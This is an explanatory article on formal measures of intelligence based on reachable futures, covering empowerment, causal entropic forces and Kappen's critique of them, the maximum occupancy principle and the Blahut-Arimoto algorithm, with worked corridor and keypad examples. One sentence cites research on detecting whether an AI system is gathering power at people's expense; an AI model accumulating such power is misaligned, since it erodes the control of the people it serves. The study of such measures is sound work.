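# Measuring intelligence by the futures an agent can reach

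## What it means to measure intelligence by reachable futures

An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot, or a program that browses the web. Several formal proposals measure an agent's intelligence, or the advantage it has, by the range of futures it can reach. Some count the paths the agent could take, others the outcomes it could reliably bring about, and others the goals it could meet. Someone using these measures doesn't have to choose a single goal for the agent first.

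The ordinary intuition behind these measures is that some things serve many ends, so they are worth having before anyone has settled on an end. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of one of these measures, begins with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without imagining the rest of their lives with and without it. Most people would also rather be rich than poor, and free than imprisoned. Board games are a cleaner example. Othello play improved when strategists discovered "mobility", the number of moves a player has available in a position. Other things being equal, a player should want more of it.

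One can turn "useful whatever the goal" into a theorem by making an assumption about goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) assumes that a person's rewards are spread evenly over all the states of the world, so that no state is more likely than another to be the one the person wants. Given that assumption and a long enough view of the future, the person's influence over what happens sets a lower bound on a (squared) measure of the reward the person can expect. The result depends heavily on the even spread. In reality, people's wants cluster around some states, and an agent with great influence over things nobody cares about gains little from it. Anyone who treats a measure that names no goal as a measure of usefulness is therefore still assuming something about goals.

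### Why people want a measure without a goal

The oldest reason to measure intelligence this way is to avoid writing a new utility function, a rule that scores situations, for each task and each body. Engineers usually use such functions to tell an adaptive system what to prefer. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed in *Empowerment* a single function for all tasks and bodies. The function, also called empowerment, is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. They had animals in mind as well as machines. An animal can't learn from its own death, but a general sense of which situations leave it more control could help it do well where it had evolved no specific response.

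Other groups have applied the idea to different problems. *AvE* (2020) applies it to machines that help people. Such a machine normally has to guess what the person is trying to do, and the paper proposes that it increase the person's control over the surroundings instead. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, want to evaluate programs that use a language model to browse, call tools and write code. Test designers must build each task by hand, and a test that checks for a few end goals can miss an agent pursuing something else. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study whether an AI system is gathering power and whether the people around it are losing power.

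The use of the word "intelligence" here comes in large part from the other main proposal. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) described a force that pushes a simulated physical system towards states from which the widest variety of future paths is available. Later that year, in the TEDx talk *A new equation for intelligence*, Wissner-Gross (2013) offered the formula for this force, F = T∇Sτ, as an equation for intelligence. Sτ is the variety of paths out to a time τ, ∇ gives the direction in which that variety grows fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. He went further in *Intelligence As a Property*, a short essay for Edge, arguing that intelligence is a process of trying to maximise future freedom of action and that scientists should stop treating it as a static property.

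### A corridor of five cells

The vocabulary is easier to learn in a world small enough that we can count the possible futures. Suppose an agent occupies one of five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5, with a wall at each end. At each step it goes left, stays or goes right, and if it hits a wall it stays where it was. It has two steps. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* uses the same rules in two dimensions, on an endless grid with five actions, where the agent can reach 5 cells in one step and 13 in two.

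A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, here the number of the agent's cell. The *state space* is the set of all descriptions that the analyst treats as different, and the analyst has some freedom to decide which differences count. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The results differ only if the feeling in the hands matters as well as the visible page. An *observation* is what the agent's sensors report of the state. An agent that can feel only whether it is touching a wall gets the same observation in cells 2, 3 and 4.

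An *action* is one thing the agent can do in a step, such as going left. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action, or the chances of each action, from what the agent has seen, such as "always go right" or "roll a die". The *horizon* is how many future steps the measurement covers, in this case two. The *accessible future* is the set of states or paths that the agent could bring about from where it is, within a stated time and by stated means. With two steps and three moves to choose from at each step, the agent can finish in any of the 5 cells if it starts from cell 3, but in only 3 cells if it starts from an end cell.

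### From counting to bits

Counting the futures an agent can reach is sometimes enough, but chance makes the count less informative. Some outcomes may be more likely than others, and some may have nothing to do with what the agent did. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, accounts for both complications, and nearly every measure in this literature uses ideas from it.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty of a random quantity, in bits:

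H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of the value x. A fair coin has 1 bit. N equally likely outcomes have log2 N bits, so five equally likely cells have 2.32, and if some cells are likelier than others the figure drops. The logarithm makes independent choices add up. An agent that controlled pieces in two separate corridors, each starting from the middle, could produce 25 combined outcomes, and log2 25 is exactly twice log2 5.

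High entropy is not control, however. Suppose a machine ignored the agent's moves and, after two steps, dropped it into a cell at random. The end cell would still have 2.32 bits of entropy, none of it the agent's doing. *Mutual information* removes this kind of credit. It is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the agent's sequence of actions, S is the state it ends in, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains once A is known. When the machine is in charge, knowing the moves leaves the full 2.32 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero. In the ordinary corridor, the moves determine the end cell, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the end cell.

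That entropy still depends on how the agent picks its moves. Two steps with three actions make nine possible sequences. If the agent starts in the middle and picks among the nine with equal probability, it ends in cell 3 three times in nine but in cell 1 only once, and the mutual information is 2.20 bits. If it instead uses only five sequences, one for each end cell (left-left, left-stay, stay-stay, stay-right, right-right), and picks each a fifth of the time, all five cells are equally likely and the mutual information rises to 2.32 bits, the maximum.

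The ceiling is the *channel capacity*, the largest mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the input. Engineers devised it for telephone lines and other noisy connections, where it is the highest rate at which messages can get through reliably. In empowerment, the input is the agent's actions and the output is its later observation or state. Salge and colleagues show that when every action sequence has exactly one result, as in the corridor, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results.

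| Starting cell | Possible end cells | Channel capacity | Mutual information if all nine sequences are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 1.35 bits |
| 2 or 4 | 4 | 2.00 bits | 1.89 bits |
| 3 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 2.20 bits |

Capacity depends on how many different results an agent's actions can produce. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same observation has no control. Its capacity is log2 1, or zero.

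Capacity is one of several ways to measure reachable futures. Causal path entropy, which Wissner-Gross and Freer use to define their force, is the entropy of the whole paths a system may take up to the horizon. POWER is the best value an agent could obtain, averaged over many possible goals.

### An open situation, its use, and the search for it

Measuring "intelligence" by reachable futures conflates three things: how open a situation is, how much of that openness an agent uses, and whether an agent that seeks openness behaves cleverly.

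The capacities in the table describe how open a situation is. They follow from the walls, the permitted moves and the horizon. A chess champion in cell 1 and a clockwork toy with the same three moves would both have a capacity of 1.58 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between a body and its environment, rather than a score for the particular controller that runs the body. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise call the ideal way of choosing actions, the one that attains the capacity, "a device for scoring the state". It does not predict what anyone will do. A better sensor or an extra limb can raise the capacity, so it can be used to compare equipment, but not how well two agents would use the same equipment.

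How much of this capacity an agent uses depends on the policy it follows. Song and colleagues call the mutual information between actions and later states under that policy *effective empowerment*. It can never exceed the capacity, because the capacity is the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, including the agent's own. But it can be much lower. For example, an agent that starts in the middle of the corridor and always goes right uses 0 of its 2.32 bits.

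Whether that is a failing depends on what the agent wants, which makes the link with intelligence less clear. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, give the example of a footballer with the ball in front of an open goal. The player could send the ball almost anywhere, so potential empowerment is high, but wanting to score leaves only one option, so actual empowerment is small. In their simulated maze, an agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. Cheese lies on one side and a shock on the other, at even odds, and the agent can't leave a side once it enters. At the start, left and right look alike to the agent, which leaves two distinguishable options and a capacity of 1 bit. If the agent picks a side blindly, it is trapped and its capacity falls to 0 bits. If it visits the cue, it learns where the cheese is, so all three actions now have different expected results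 and its capacity rises to log2 3, or 1.58 bits. The best plan is to visit the cue and then go to the cheese. But by Wilson and colleagues' account, an agent that loves cheese and always follows this plan has an actual empowerment of 0 throughout, because it never does anything else.

So a competent agent with one fixed goal can score zero on used openness, while an agent that picks its moves blindly in the corridor scores 2.20 bits out of 2.32. The measure starts to resemble a measure of competence only when the goals vary. If a capable agent in the middle cell gets a different target each time, with all five equally likely, it has to use the full 2.32 bits to succeed. Song and colleagues therefore hypothesize that effective empowerment should track mean reward across diverse goals. Even then, using all the bits does not guarantee success. An agent that always finished one cell to the right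 of its target, and in cell 1 when the target was cell 5, would also use 2.32 bits but miss every time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, in which shuffling goals and outcomes leaves the information unchanged but reduces every chance of success to zero.

An openness-seeking agent prefers states with large accessible futures and moves towards them, and the claim is that intelligent behaviour follows. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that seeking such states is easily confused with using the capacity available in the current one. A capacity is already a maximum, so strictly an agent cannot maximise it by choosing better actions where it is. Policies trained for "empowerment maximisation" instead come close to the capacity of their current state, travel to states where the capacity is high, or do both.

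In the corridor, an openness-seeker walks to cell 3 and has no reason to leave, which nobody would call clever. In richer simulations, Wissner-Gross and Freer report much more striking behaviour from their force. One disc knocks a smaller disc into a tube to free a third, which they read as tool use, and a pair of discs pull a string together. These results support the claim that seeking openness *can* produce clever-looking behaviour in worlds laid out like theirs, but they are weaker evidence that it generally will. Salge and colleagues, who are sympathetic, say that the work on empowerment does not yet settle their own hypotheses about behaviour. As a counterexample, they note that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to a low-empowerment state, even if somebody wants that state reached. In the corridor, such an agent would not go to cell 1 to collect a reward.

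### The decisions a measurer has to make

Measuring intelligence by reachable futures requires several decisions, roughly in this order. A researcher first chooses whether to measure paths, outcomes or goals, and decides which futures count as different. The researcher then sets the horizon, draws the boundary between the agent and its world, and lists the actions the agent may take. If the world is too large to enumerate, the researcher chooses an approximation that the available computers can calculate. If the world's rules are unknown, the researcher estimates the measure from records of behaviour. The last step is to test the result against independent evidence to find out whether it reflects what the agent is able to do.

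## Measuring the variety of future paths

Counting paths keeps more detail than counting outcomes. Two journeys that end in the same cell are one outcome, but two paths if they went through different cells. The best-known measure of this kind is causal path entropy, which Wissner-Gross and Freer introduced in a 2013 paper in *Physical Review Letters* and used to define a force.

### From rubber bands to paths

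An entropic force comes from counting arrangements. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules have many more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, so random jostling tends to crumple them. Physicists call each detailed arrangement a *microstate*. A coarse description that many arrangements share, such as the length of the band, is a *macrostate*. The force is

F = T ∇S(X)

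where S(X) is the entropy of macrostate X and T is the temperature.

Wissner-Gross and Freer keep this equation but change the microstates. In their version a microstate is a whole path, x(t), that the system follows from now until a time τ later. Two paths belong to the same macrostate if they begin in the same state, x(0). Every present state therefore has its own macrostate, made up of all the paths that lead out of it, and the entropy of that macrostate is the causal path entropy:

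Sc(X, τ) = −kB ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

Pr(x(t) | x(0)) is the probability that the system follows the path x(t), given where it starts, and the integral runs over all paths. This is the entropy formula from the previous section with paths in place of single values. The natural logarithm and Boltzmann's constant kB only change the units from bits to those of physics. For each path, the formula adds up the probabilities of all the ways the surroundings could develop, so only the system's own path counts.

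The causal entropic force is then

F(X0, τ) = Tc ∇Sc(X, τ), taken at the present state X0.

Its only free parameters are the horizon τ and the strength Tc, or "causal path temperature".

The force vanishes in three cases. If the dynamics are the same at every position, all starting points have equally varied futures, so no direction leads to more variety. If τ shrinks to zero, there are no future paths to compare. If the system and its surroundings are both deterministic, each starting state has exactly one path. Path entropy is zero without a source of chance, but channel capacity can still be positive because it is calculated over all the actions the agent could choose. It was 2.32 bits in the middle of a fully deterministic corridor.

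In the letter the chance comes from a heat bath at temperature Tr, which gives the forced parts of the system a random kick at short, regular intervals. The force on part j becomes

Fj = −(2Tc / Tr) ∫ fj(0) Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

where fj(0) is the first kick. This is an average over the possible first kicks, each weighted by the diversity of the longer paths that it makes reachable. The diversity covers the whole system, including parts that the force doesn't act on.

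### The corridor with random moves

Suppose the agent in the five-cell corridor picks left, stay or right with equal probability at each of its two steps, and a path is the sequence of cells it occupies. From cell 3, the nine possible move sequences give nine different paths, so the path entropy is log2 9, or 3.17 bits.

From cell 1 there is less variety, because going left and staying both leave the agent in cell 1. The first step has two results, with chances of 2/3 and 1/3, which is worth 0.92 bits. The second step is worth another 0.92 bits if the agent is still in cell 1, and 1.58 bits if it has reached cell 2. The total is

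0.92 + (2/3 × 0.92) + (1/3 × 1.58) = 2.06 bits.

The same sum for cell 2 gives 2.95 bits. Path entropy therefore rises by 0.89 bits from cell 1 to cell 2 and by 0.22 bits from cell 2 to cell 3. A causal entropic force would push the agent towards the middle, and harder near a wall.

If we join the two ends of the corridor to make a ring, no move is blocked. Every cell then has nine equally likely paths, or 3.17 bits, so the force is zero everywhere.

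### Four simulated worlds

Wissner-Gross and Freer tried the force on four mechanical systems. In the simplest, it pushed a particle in a two-dimensional box to the centre. They explain that the centre is farthest from the boundaries, so random motion can carry the particle along the widest range of paths from there. Ordinary diffusion would also have moved the particle's average position towards the centre, but its most likely position would have stayed where it began.

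The second system was a cart with a pole hinged to it, a standard test in control engineering. The force acted only on the cart, and the pole started out hanging down. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright, with small wobbles that reminded Wissner-Gross and Freer of the way people sway when they stand. Their explanation is that an upright pole can fall to any other angle using little energy. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, which would limit the variety of its angular momentum.

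The third was a puzzle modelled on tool-use experiments with chimpanzees and crows. A large disc, which stood for the animal, was too wide to enter a tube that held a small disc. Another small disc lay outside the tube. Under the force, the large disc bumped the loose disc into the tube, where it knocked the trapped disc free. The large disc could then push the freed disc around.

In the fourth, two discs in separate compartments each had a handle on one end of a shared string, and a target object was out of reach. Each disc moved under an independent force. The designers chose masses and drag so that pulling together moved the target far more than pulling separately, and they staggered the starting positions so that the discs had to coordinate their timing. The discs lined up, pushed down on both handles together and brought the target within reach.

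Wissner-Gross and Freer found non-trivial behaviour in all four systems when two conditions held. The energy scale of the force, kBTc, had to be larger than the system's characteristic energy, such as the energy needed to lift the hanging pole. The horizon τ also had to be longer than the system's characteristic time, such as the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle under gravity.

Wissner-Gross and Freer say that, to their knowledge, no simple physical process had completed such standard animal tests before, and they suggest a "potentially universal" thermodynamic model of adaptive behaviour. The comparison is generous, because a crow has to work out from limited experience what a stick will do, whereas the force on a disc comes from an average over the paths that the true physics allows. Wissner-Gross and Freer do suggest that a real agent might sample futures from a learned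 model of its world. In both puzzles, the designers built a world in which solving the puzzle opened up more paths, so we can learn little from the results about worlds where it doesn't.

### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, makes the most serious technical criticism, arguing that the causal path entropy of such systems is the same in every state. If so, its gradient is zero, and no force acts on the particle, the cart or the discs.

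He starts with time in discrete steps. At each step the system moves according to its own dynamics and then receives a random Gaussian kick. If the next state depends only on the present one, the entropy of a whole path is a sum of contributions from the individual steps. Each contribution is the uncertainty about the next state once the present state is known, averaged over where the system might be by then. For a one-dimensional Gaussian kick with variance ν, that uncertainty is

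s = ½ log(2πν) + ½

The only variable in this expression is ν. If the noise is state-independent, meaning that ν is the same in every state, the total is the same for every starting state. Kappen says that all the letter's examples have noise of this kind.

Path entropy does not measure how widely futures spread out from a state. A pole balanced upright can end up almost anywhere after a few small kicks, while a hanging pole stays close to where it was. But once we know the path so far, the only uncertainty at each step is the latest kick, and the kicks are equally uncertain in both cases. The upright pole's paths are therefore no more varied under the formula, even though its destinations are more widely spread. This undercuts the letter's explanation of the balancing, which refers to the range of angles the pole can reach.

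The letter's formula for the force leads to the same conclusion. With Gaussian kicks of fixed size and no boundaries, the probability of a path depends only on the squares of its kicks. Equal first kicks to the left and right therefore have the same weight but opposite signs, so they cancel.

Kappen shows that the total entropy diverges as the time steps become infinitely short. Halving the time step halves the variance of each kick, which lowers the entropy of each step by half a bit, but it also doubles the number of steps.

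The usual repair is *relative entropy*, which measures how far one distribution of paths departs from another. For a system with drift f (its average motion when the noise is ignored) and a reference process with drift g and the same noise, Kappen gives

K(x0) = ½ ⟨∫ uᵀ ν⁻¹ u dt⟩, with u = f − g

where the brackets denote an average over paths. This quantity is finite and does depend on the starting state, so its gradient could provide a force. But it also depends on g, and Wissner-Gross and Freer never specify a reference process. If g equals f, K is zero everywhere and the force disappears again.

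### What the walls contribute

The corridor's path entropy varies from cell to cell because the corridor breaks Kappen's assumption, so it doesn't contradict him. The random moves are the same everywhere, but at each end the wall makes two of them lead to the same cell, so there is less uncertainty about the next cell. Whether the letter's force survives therefore depends on how the letter's walls affect paths.

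Wissner-Gross and Freer do give the boundaries a role. They confine the system to an allowed region in order to break the symmetry that would otherwise cancel the force, and they assign zero probability to paths that run outside it. This could mean at least two things. Perhaps a path that hits the edge ends there, so the probability it carried is lost or passes to the surviving paths. Or perhaps the system bounces off the edge, in which case no path ever leaves and the rule removes nothing. The corridor shows how much such rules matter:

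| Rule at the wall | Cell 1 or 5 | Cell 2 or 4 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stays where it was | 2.06 bits | 2.95 bits | 3.17 bits |
| The path ends and its probability is lost | 1.76 bits | 2.82 bits | 3.17 bits |
| The path is impossible and the others become equally likely | 2.32 bits | 3.00 bits | 3.17 bits |
| No walls (a ring) | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

The first three rules all push towards the middle, but with different strengths. Kappen accepts that absorbing walls, which end a path, could make the entropy depend on the state. He adds that any interesting behaviour would then come entirely from the system's interaction with the walls.

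Kappen, however, says the letter's walls are elastic and argues that elastic collisions leave the entropy unchanged, because a path that bounces is the mirror image of one that doesn't. This is right as long as the system's description includes momentum as well as position, as the letter's does. A ball's position and momentum after a bounce determine its motion before the bounce, so two different paths never merge. If we recorded position alone, a ball that had bounced and one that hadn't could look the same, and the wall would reduce the variety of paths.

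Kappen allows one more exception. If part of the system is hidden, the next visible state no longer depends only on the present visible state, and his sum no longer applies. He thinks this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles. It would not explain the particle or the pole, and the letter doesn't mention hidden variables as a requirement.

The entropy formula as printed gives no force if the walls are elastic and the system is fully described. If the walls remove paths, it gives a force that comes only from the boundaries. Neither reading explains why the pole stands up. Wissner-Gross and Freer appear not to have published a reply. In an earlier comment, *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) points out that he had published similar relations between force and entropy about a decade before, in a simpler model of particles that form an elastic body.

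*Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes agents that estimate causal path entropy at their current location and navigate by following its gradient. It also cites work in which populations of such agents form spatial patterns. Anyone who reports a path entropy of this kind needs to state the noise, the time step and the boundary rule, since each can change the result or remove the entropic force.

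### The claims made around the letter

Much of the public argument was instead about how far toy physics can explain intelligence. On the day the letter appeared, Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) quoted Wissner-Gross as calling the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence". He had founded a company to look for commercial uses for it in robotics, economics and defence. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who evolves simulated robots, called the results impressive but had reservations, which he thought might be due to differences in jargon between fields.

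The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Ernest Davis criticised the work in The New Yorker that year. One of their objections, according to *Stuck in the middle again* (Ball, 2013), was that the physics is made up, because real particles show no sign of looking ahead and choosing the most varied future. Davis told Ball that physicists may like a simple equation that produces something roughly like intelligence, but that he and Marcus wanted explanatory or computational power and cared "very little about parsimony".

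Ball, a science writer, at first defended the letter against Marcus and Davis. He argued that physicists often learn by asking what would happen if a system obeyed some invented rule, even if nothing in nature obeys it. He softened his defence after watching a promotional video for the company's software, Entropica. The video included claims that Entropica could reproduce complex human behaviours and earn money trading stocks without being told to. Ball wondered whether it had really made money or had only done reasonably well in a simple market simulation. He concluded that the letter was interesting exploratory physics, and that Marcus and Davis were mainly criticising the claims made around it.

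That distinction is fair, although the letter is somewhat less modest than Ball said. It includes the phrase "potentially universal" and suggests applications to wealth, cosmology and planetary ecosystems. The objection about made-up physics matters less to someone who wants a measure, because a measure of open futures can be useful even if particles don't seek them. But it does have to take different values in different states, and Kappen's comment casts doubt on whether the letter's measure does.

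### Giving every path the same weight

Later researchers changed the definition in ways that avoid some of these problems. Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, give every available future path the same probability, regardless of how likely the physics makes it. The probability of a first step is then proportional to the number of paths that begin with it, and the entropy is the logarithm of the total number of paths. This is the third row of the table above. If a wall in the corridor makes a move impossible, an agent in cell 1 has five two-step paths. Two begin by staying and three begin by going right, so the agent goes right with probability 3/5.

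Mann and Garnett wanted to explain why groups stick together. In their simplest example, several agents choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to just one, and nobody knows which is which. In either possible world there are five final options, so equal weighting sends each agent through the richer door with probability 4/5. Averaged over the two worlds, the probability that A out of N agents pick the first door is

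P(A) = ½ C(N, A) (4^A + 4^(N−A)) / 5^N

where C(N, A) is the number of ways to choose A agents from N. With eight agents, all eight go through the same door about 17% of the time. If each had tossed a fair coin, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

Mann and Garnett extend the example to branching trees of unknown size, in which some branches may die out. If branches never die out, and A agents have already chosen one door and B the other, the next agent picks the first door with probability (A + 1)/(A + B + 2). The rule resembles Weber's law, under which people and animals respond to proportions rather than absolute differences.

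They describe the principle as a statement about an observer's ignorance. We assume that we know nothing about which long-term path each agent will take, and we use this to infer something about its choice now. They claim that social rules which tend to maximise entropy have evolved, not that individual animals maximise it. The cohesion comes from averaging over worlds that the whole group shares. The model describes a pattern that observers can look for, but it does not explain how an uninformed animal would come to favour the richer door.

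### The maximum occupancy principle

The other version includes the agent's own choices in the entropy. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) proposes the maximum occupancy principle, which holds that the goal of behaviour is to visit as wide a range of future actions and states as possible. Food and safety matter to such an agent because they allow it to keep acting.

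The value of a state s under a policy π is

V(s) = α H(A | s) + β Σ π(a | s) H(S′ | s, a) + γ Σ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The first term is the entropy of the agent's next action. The second is the uncertainty about the next state, S′, after the agent has chosen its action. The third is the average value of the state it reaches next, which makes the equation recursive. The weights α and β set how much the two kinds of variety count, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this is the only measure that meets three conditions: rarer paths add more than common ones, the measure changes smoothly with probability, and the occupancy of a path is the sum of the occupancies of its parts. They also prove that the best achievable values are unique and that a simple iterative calculation finds them.

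A corridor whose walls remove moves gives a simple example of the recursion, with α = 1, β = 0, two steps of lookahead and no discount. With one step left, cell 1 has two moves and a value of log2 2, or 1 bit, while cell 2 has three moves and a value of log2 3, or 1.58 bits. With two steps left, the best value of cell 1 is log2(2^1 + 2^1.58), which is log2 5, or 2.32 bits. The best policy goes right with probability 3/5, the same as under Mann and Garnett's equal weighting. But if bumping into the wall still counts as a move, every cell has three moves and the agent no longer prefers the middle.

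An *absorbing state* is one that the agent can never leave, such as death. Only one action is ever available there, so the state's value is zero and the agent avoids it. This definition of value therefore makes the agent try to survive without any reward for staying alive.

In simulations, the principle produced much livelier behaviour than a conventional reward. One world had four rooms with a food source in each, and every step used energy. Unless the food provided very little energy, the occupancy-seeking agent stored energy and eventually visited the whole arena, while an agent rewarded for eating lingered near one food source and a random walker starved early. When its energy ran low, the occupancy-seeking agent went straight to the food.

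Another world had a mouse, a cat and one food source. The mouse learned to lead the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90% of cases. A cart with a pole kept swinging the pole from side to side, while a cart rewarded for survival held it nearly still. A simulated four-legged robot learned to stay on its feet, walk and sometimes jump, with no reward for any of this.

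Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made these comparisons fairer by adding random actions to the reward-seeking agents until they lived about as long as the occupancy-seekers. Still, the designers supplied much of the agents' purpose. They decided that the cart's run ends when the pole tilts beyond 36 degrees, which gives the agent a reason to keep the pole up. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that absorbing states and internal states such as energy are critical for interesting behaviour. In open space without such limits, the principle produces only a random walk, which is consistent with Kappen's result.

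The choice of reference also matters here. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that replacing the entropy of the action with its relative entropy, measured against a default policy that picks evenly among the available actions, removes the agent's preference for states with more actions. If that is all it maximises, the agent becomes a random walker that doesn't avoid death.

The basic version assumes the agent sees its state exactly. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) extends it to agents that receive noisy observations and must form beliefs about what they can't see.

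### A coin adds variety

All these measures, like the plain entropy of the end cell, also count variety that the agent did not cause, so they are flawed measures of what an agent can do. An agent in cell 3 of the corridor that always goes right follows one path, so its path entropy is 0 bits. If we disconnect its controls and let a fair coin choose between left and right at each step, there are four equally likely paths, and the path entropy rises to 2 bits even though the agent no longer controls where it goes.

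The second term of the occupancy equation rewards this kind of variety directly, since it measures the uncertainty that remains after the agent has acted. In one experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that any move there sent the agent to a random neighbouring location. The larger β was, the more time the agent spent in that room. Agents that looked further ahead spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably reach food from it. In a version of the cart experiment where the controls sometimes failed on one side, a cart with a high β moved to the unreliable side, which in some cases shortened its lifespan considerably.

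Setting β to zero removes the reward for outside noise but doesn't guarantee that the agent controls anything. An agent with three disconnected buttons can press them at random and collect 1.58 bits of action entropy at every step without affecting the world.

An agent can also have the most varied future available and still usually fail to learn something it could have found out in one move. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) built a world of five states in which one opening move reveals an unknown fact about how the world works and the other opening moves reveal nothing about it. With α and β both set to 1, and policies that depend only on the current state, every optimal occupancy-seeking agent learns the fact with probability 1/3. They constructed the example to expose this problem, and the maximum occupancy principle was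 not designed to gather evidence.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention that making β negative in their own equation favours control. The agent then loses value when the results of its actions are unpredictable, so it prefers places where it has many actions and can tell what each will do. They describe this as an approximation to empowerment.

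## Measuring control over the future

Empowerment, the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later observation, leaves out the variety that the agent doesn't cause. For an agent in state s with a horizon of n steps, it is

Eₙ(s) = max I(A; O)

where A is a whole sequence of n actions and O is the observation that follows the last one. The maximum is over every probability distribution the agent could use to choose A. To calculate it, a researcher needs a list of the action sequences and the chance p(o | a) of each observation after each sequence, starting from s.

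The usual calculation also assumes that the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance and doesn't look again until the end. Researchers can then treat each sequence as one large action. However, the calculation can understate control in an unreliable world, because an agent that looked after every step could correct its mistakes.

### When every sequence has one result

If each sequence has exactly one result, as in the corridor, empowerment is log2 N, where N is the number of observations the agent can reach.

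Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv first illustrated the measure with a maze. Salge and colleagues describe a version on a 10-by-10 grid, in which the agent can move north, east, south or west or stay put, and observes only its location. An outer boundary and internal walls block some moves. Five steps allow 5⁵, or 3,125, action sequences, but these lead to far fewer end points, so a cell's empowerment can be found just by counting the cells the agent can reach within five steps.

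On an unbounded grid without walls, an agent could reach 61 cells (5.93 bits). If the grid had an outer boundary but no internal walls, the agent could reach 59 cells (5.88 bits) from any of the four central cells and 21 (4.39 bits) from a corner. Internal walls reduce these numbers further. An agent can reach six cells (2.58 bits) from the dead end of a long passage with no branches, and 11 (3.46 bits) from the middle of one. A map of empowerment therefore shows which places are close to much of the maze.

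### When actions can misfire

Suppose an agent in the middle of the five-cell corridor has one step and two buttons, left and right. Faulty wiring swaps their effects 10% of the time. The best the agent can do is press each button half the time, which makes cells 2 and 4 equally likely, so the end cell has 1 bit of entropy. But someone who knows which button the agent pressed is still unsure of the result. The remaining uncertainty is

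H(O | A) = −0.1 log2 0.1 − 0.9 log2 0.9 = 0.47 bits

so empowerment is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits.

If the wiring swaps the buttons at random half the time, the end cell still has 1 bit of entropy, but it no longer depends on which button the agent presses, so empowerment is zero. If the wiring swaps them every time, empowerment returns to 1 bit because the button again determines the end cell, and an agent that knows about the swap can use the buttons just as well as before.

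### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

In that example the two buttons were equally reliable, so pressing them equally often was best. When some actions are more reliable than others, the best mix is harder to work out. In 1972, Blahut and Arimoto published the standard method for finding it.

Suppose an agent stands in front of a locked door with a keypad. One of the 1,000 three-digit codes opens it. At each step, the agent can enter one code and then see whether the door is open or shut. The lock sticks, so the right code works only half the time. The 999 wrong codes all have the same result, so we can treat them as one action.

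The algorithm begins with any mix of actions that gives each one some chance. Each round then has three steps:

1. Calculate the overall chance of each observation under the current mix, q(o) = Σ p(a) p(o | a).
2. Score each action by how far its results depart from that overall pattern, d(a) = Σ p(o | a) log2 [p(o | a) / q(o)].
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

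The average score, weighted by the current mix, is the mutual information under that mix, and it serves as the estimate of empowerment.

Suppose the agent begins by entering the right code half the time. The door then opens a quarter of the time. The right code scores

½ log2 (0.5 / 0.25) + ½ log2 (0.5 / 0.75) = 0.208

and a wrong code, after which the door is certain to stay shut, scores log2 (1 / 0.75) = 0.415. The average is 0.311 bits. Multiplying by 2^0.208 and 2^0.415 and rescaling lowers the chance of the right code from 0.5 to 0.464, and the next round starts from there.

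| Round | Chance of entering the right code | Score of the right code | Score of a wrong code | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.415 | 0.311 bits |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.317 bits |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.320 bits |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 bits |

The best mix uses wrong codes more often because their result is certain, whereas the right code only sometimes opens the door. At the limit, both actions have the same score, so changing the mix further can't help.

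The true value always lies between the current estimate and the highest score, so after three rounds it is between 0.320 and 0.359 bits. Salge and colleagues suggest stopping after a fixed number of rounds, or when the estimate barely changes. They also warn against starting any action at probability zero, because multiplication can never raise it above zero.

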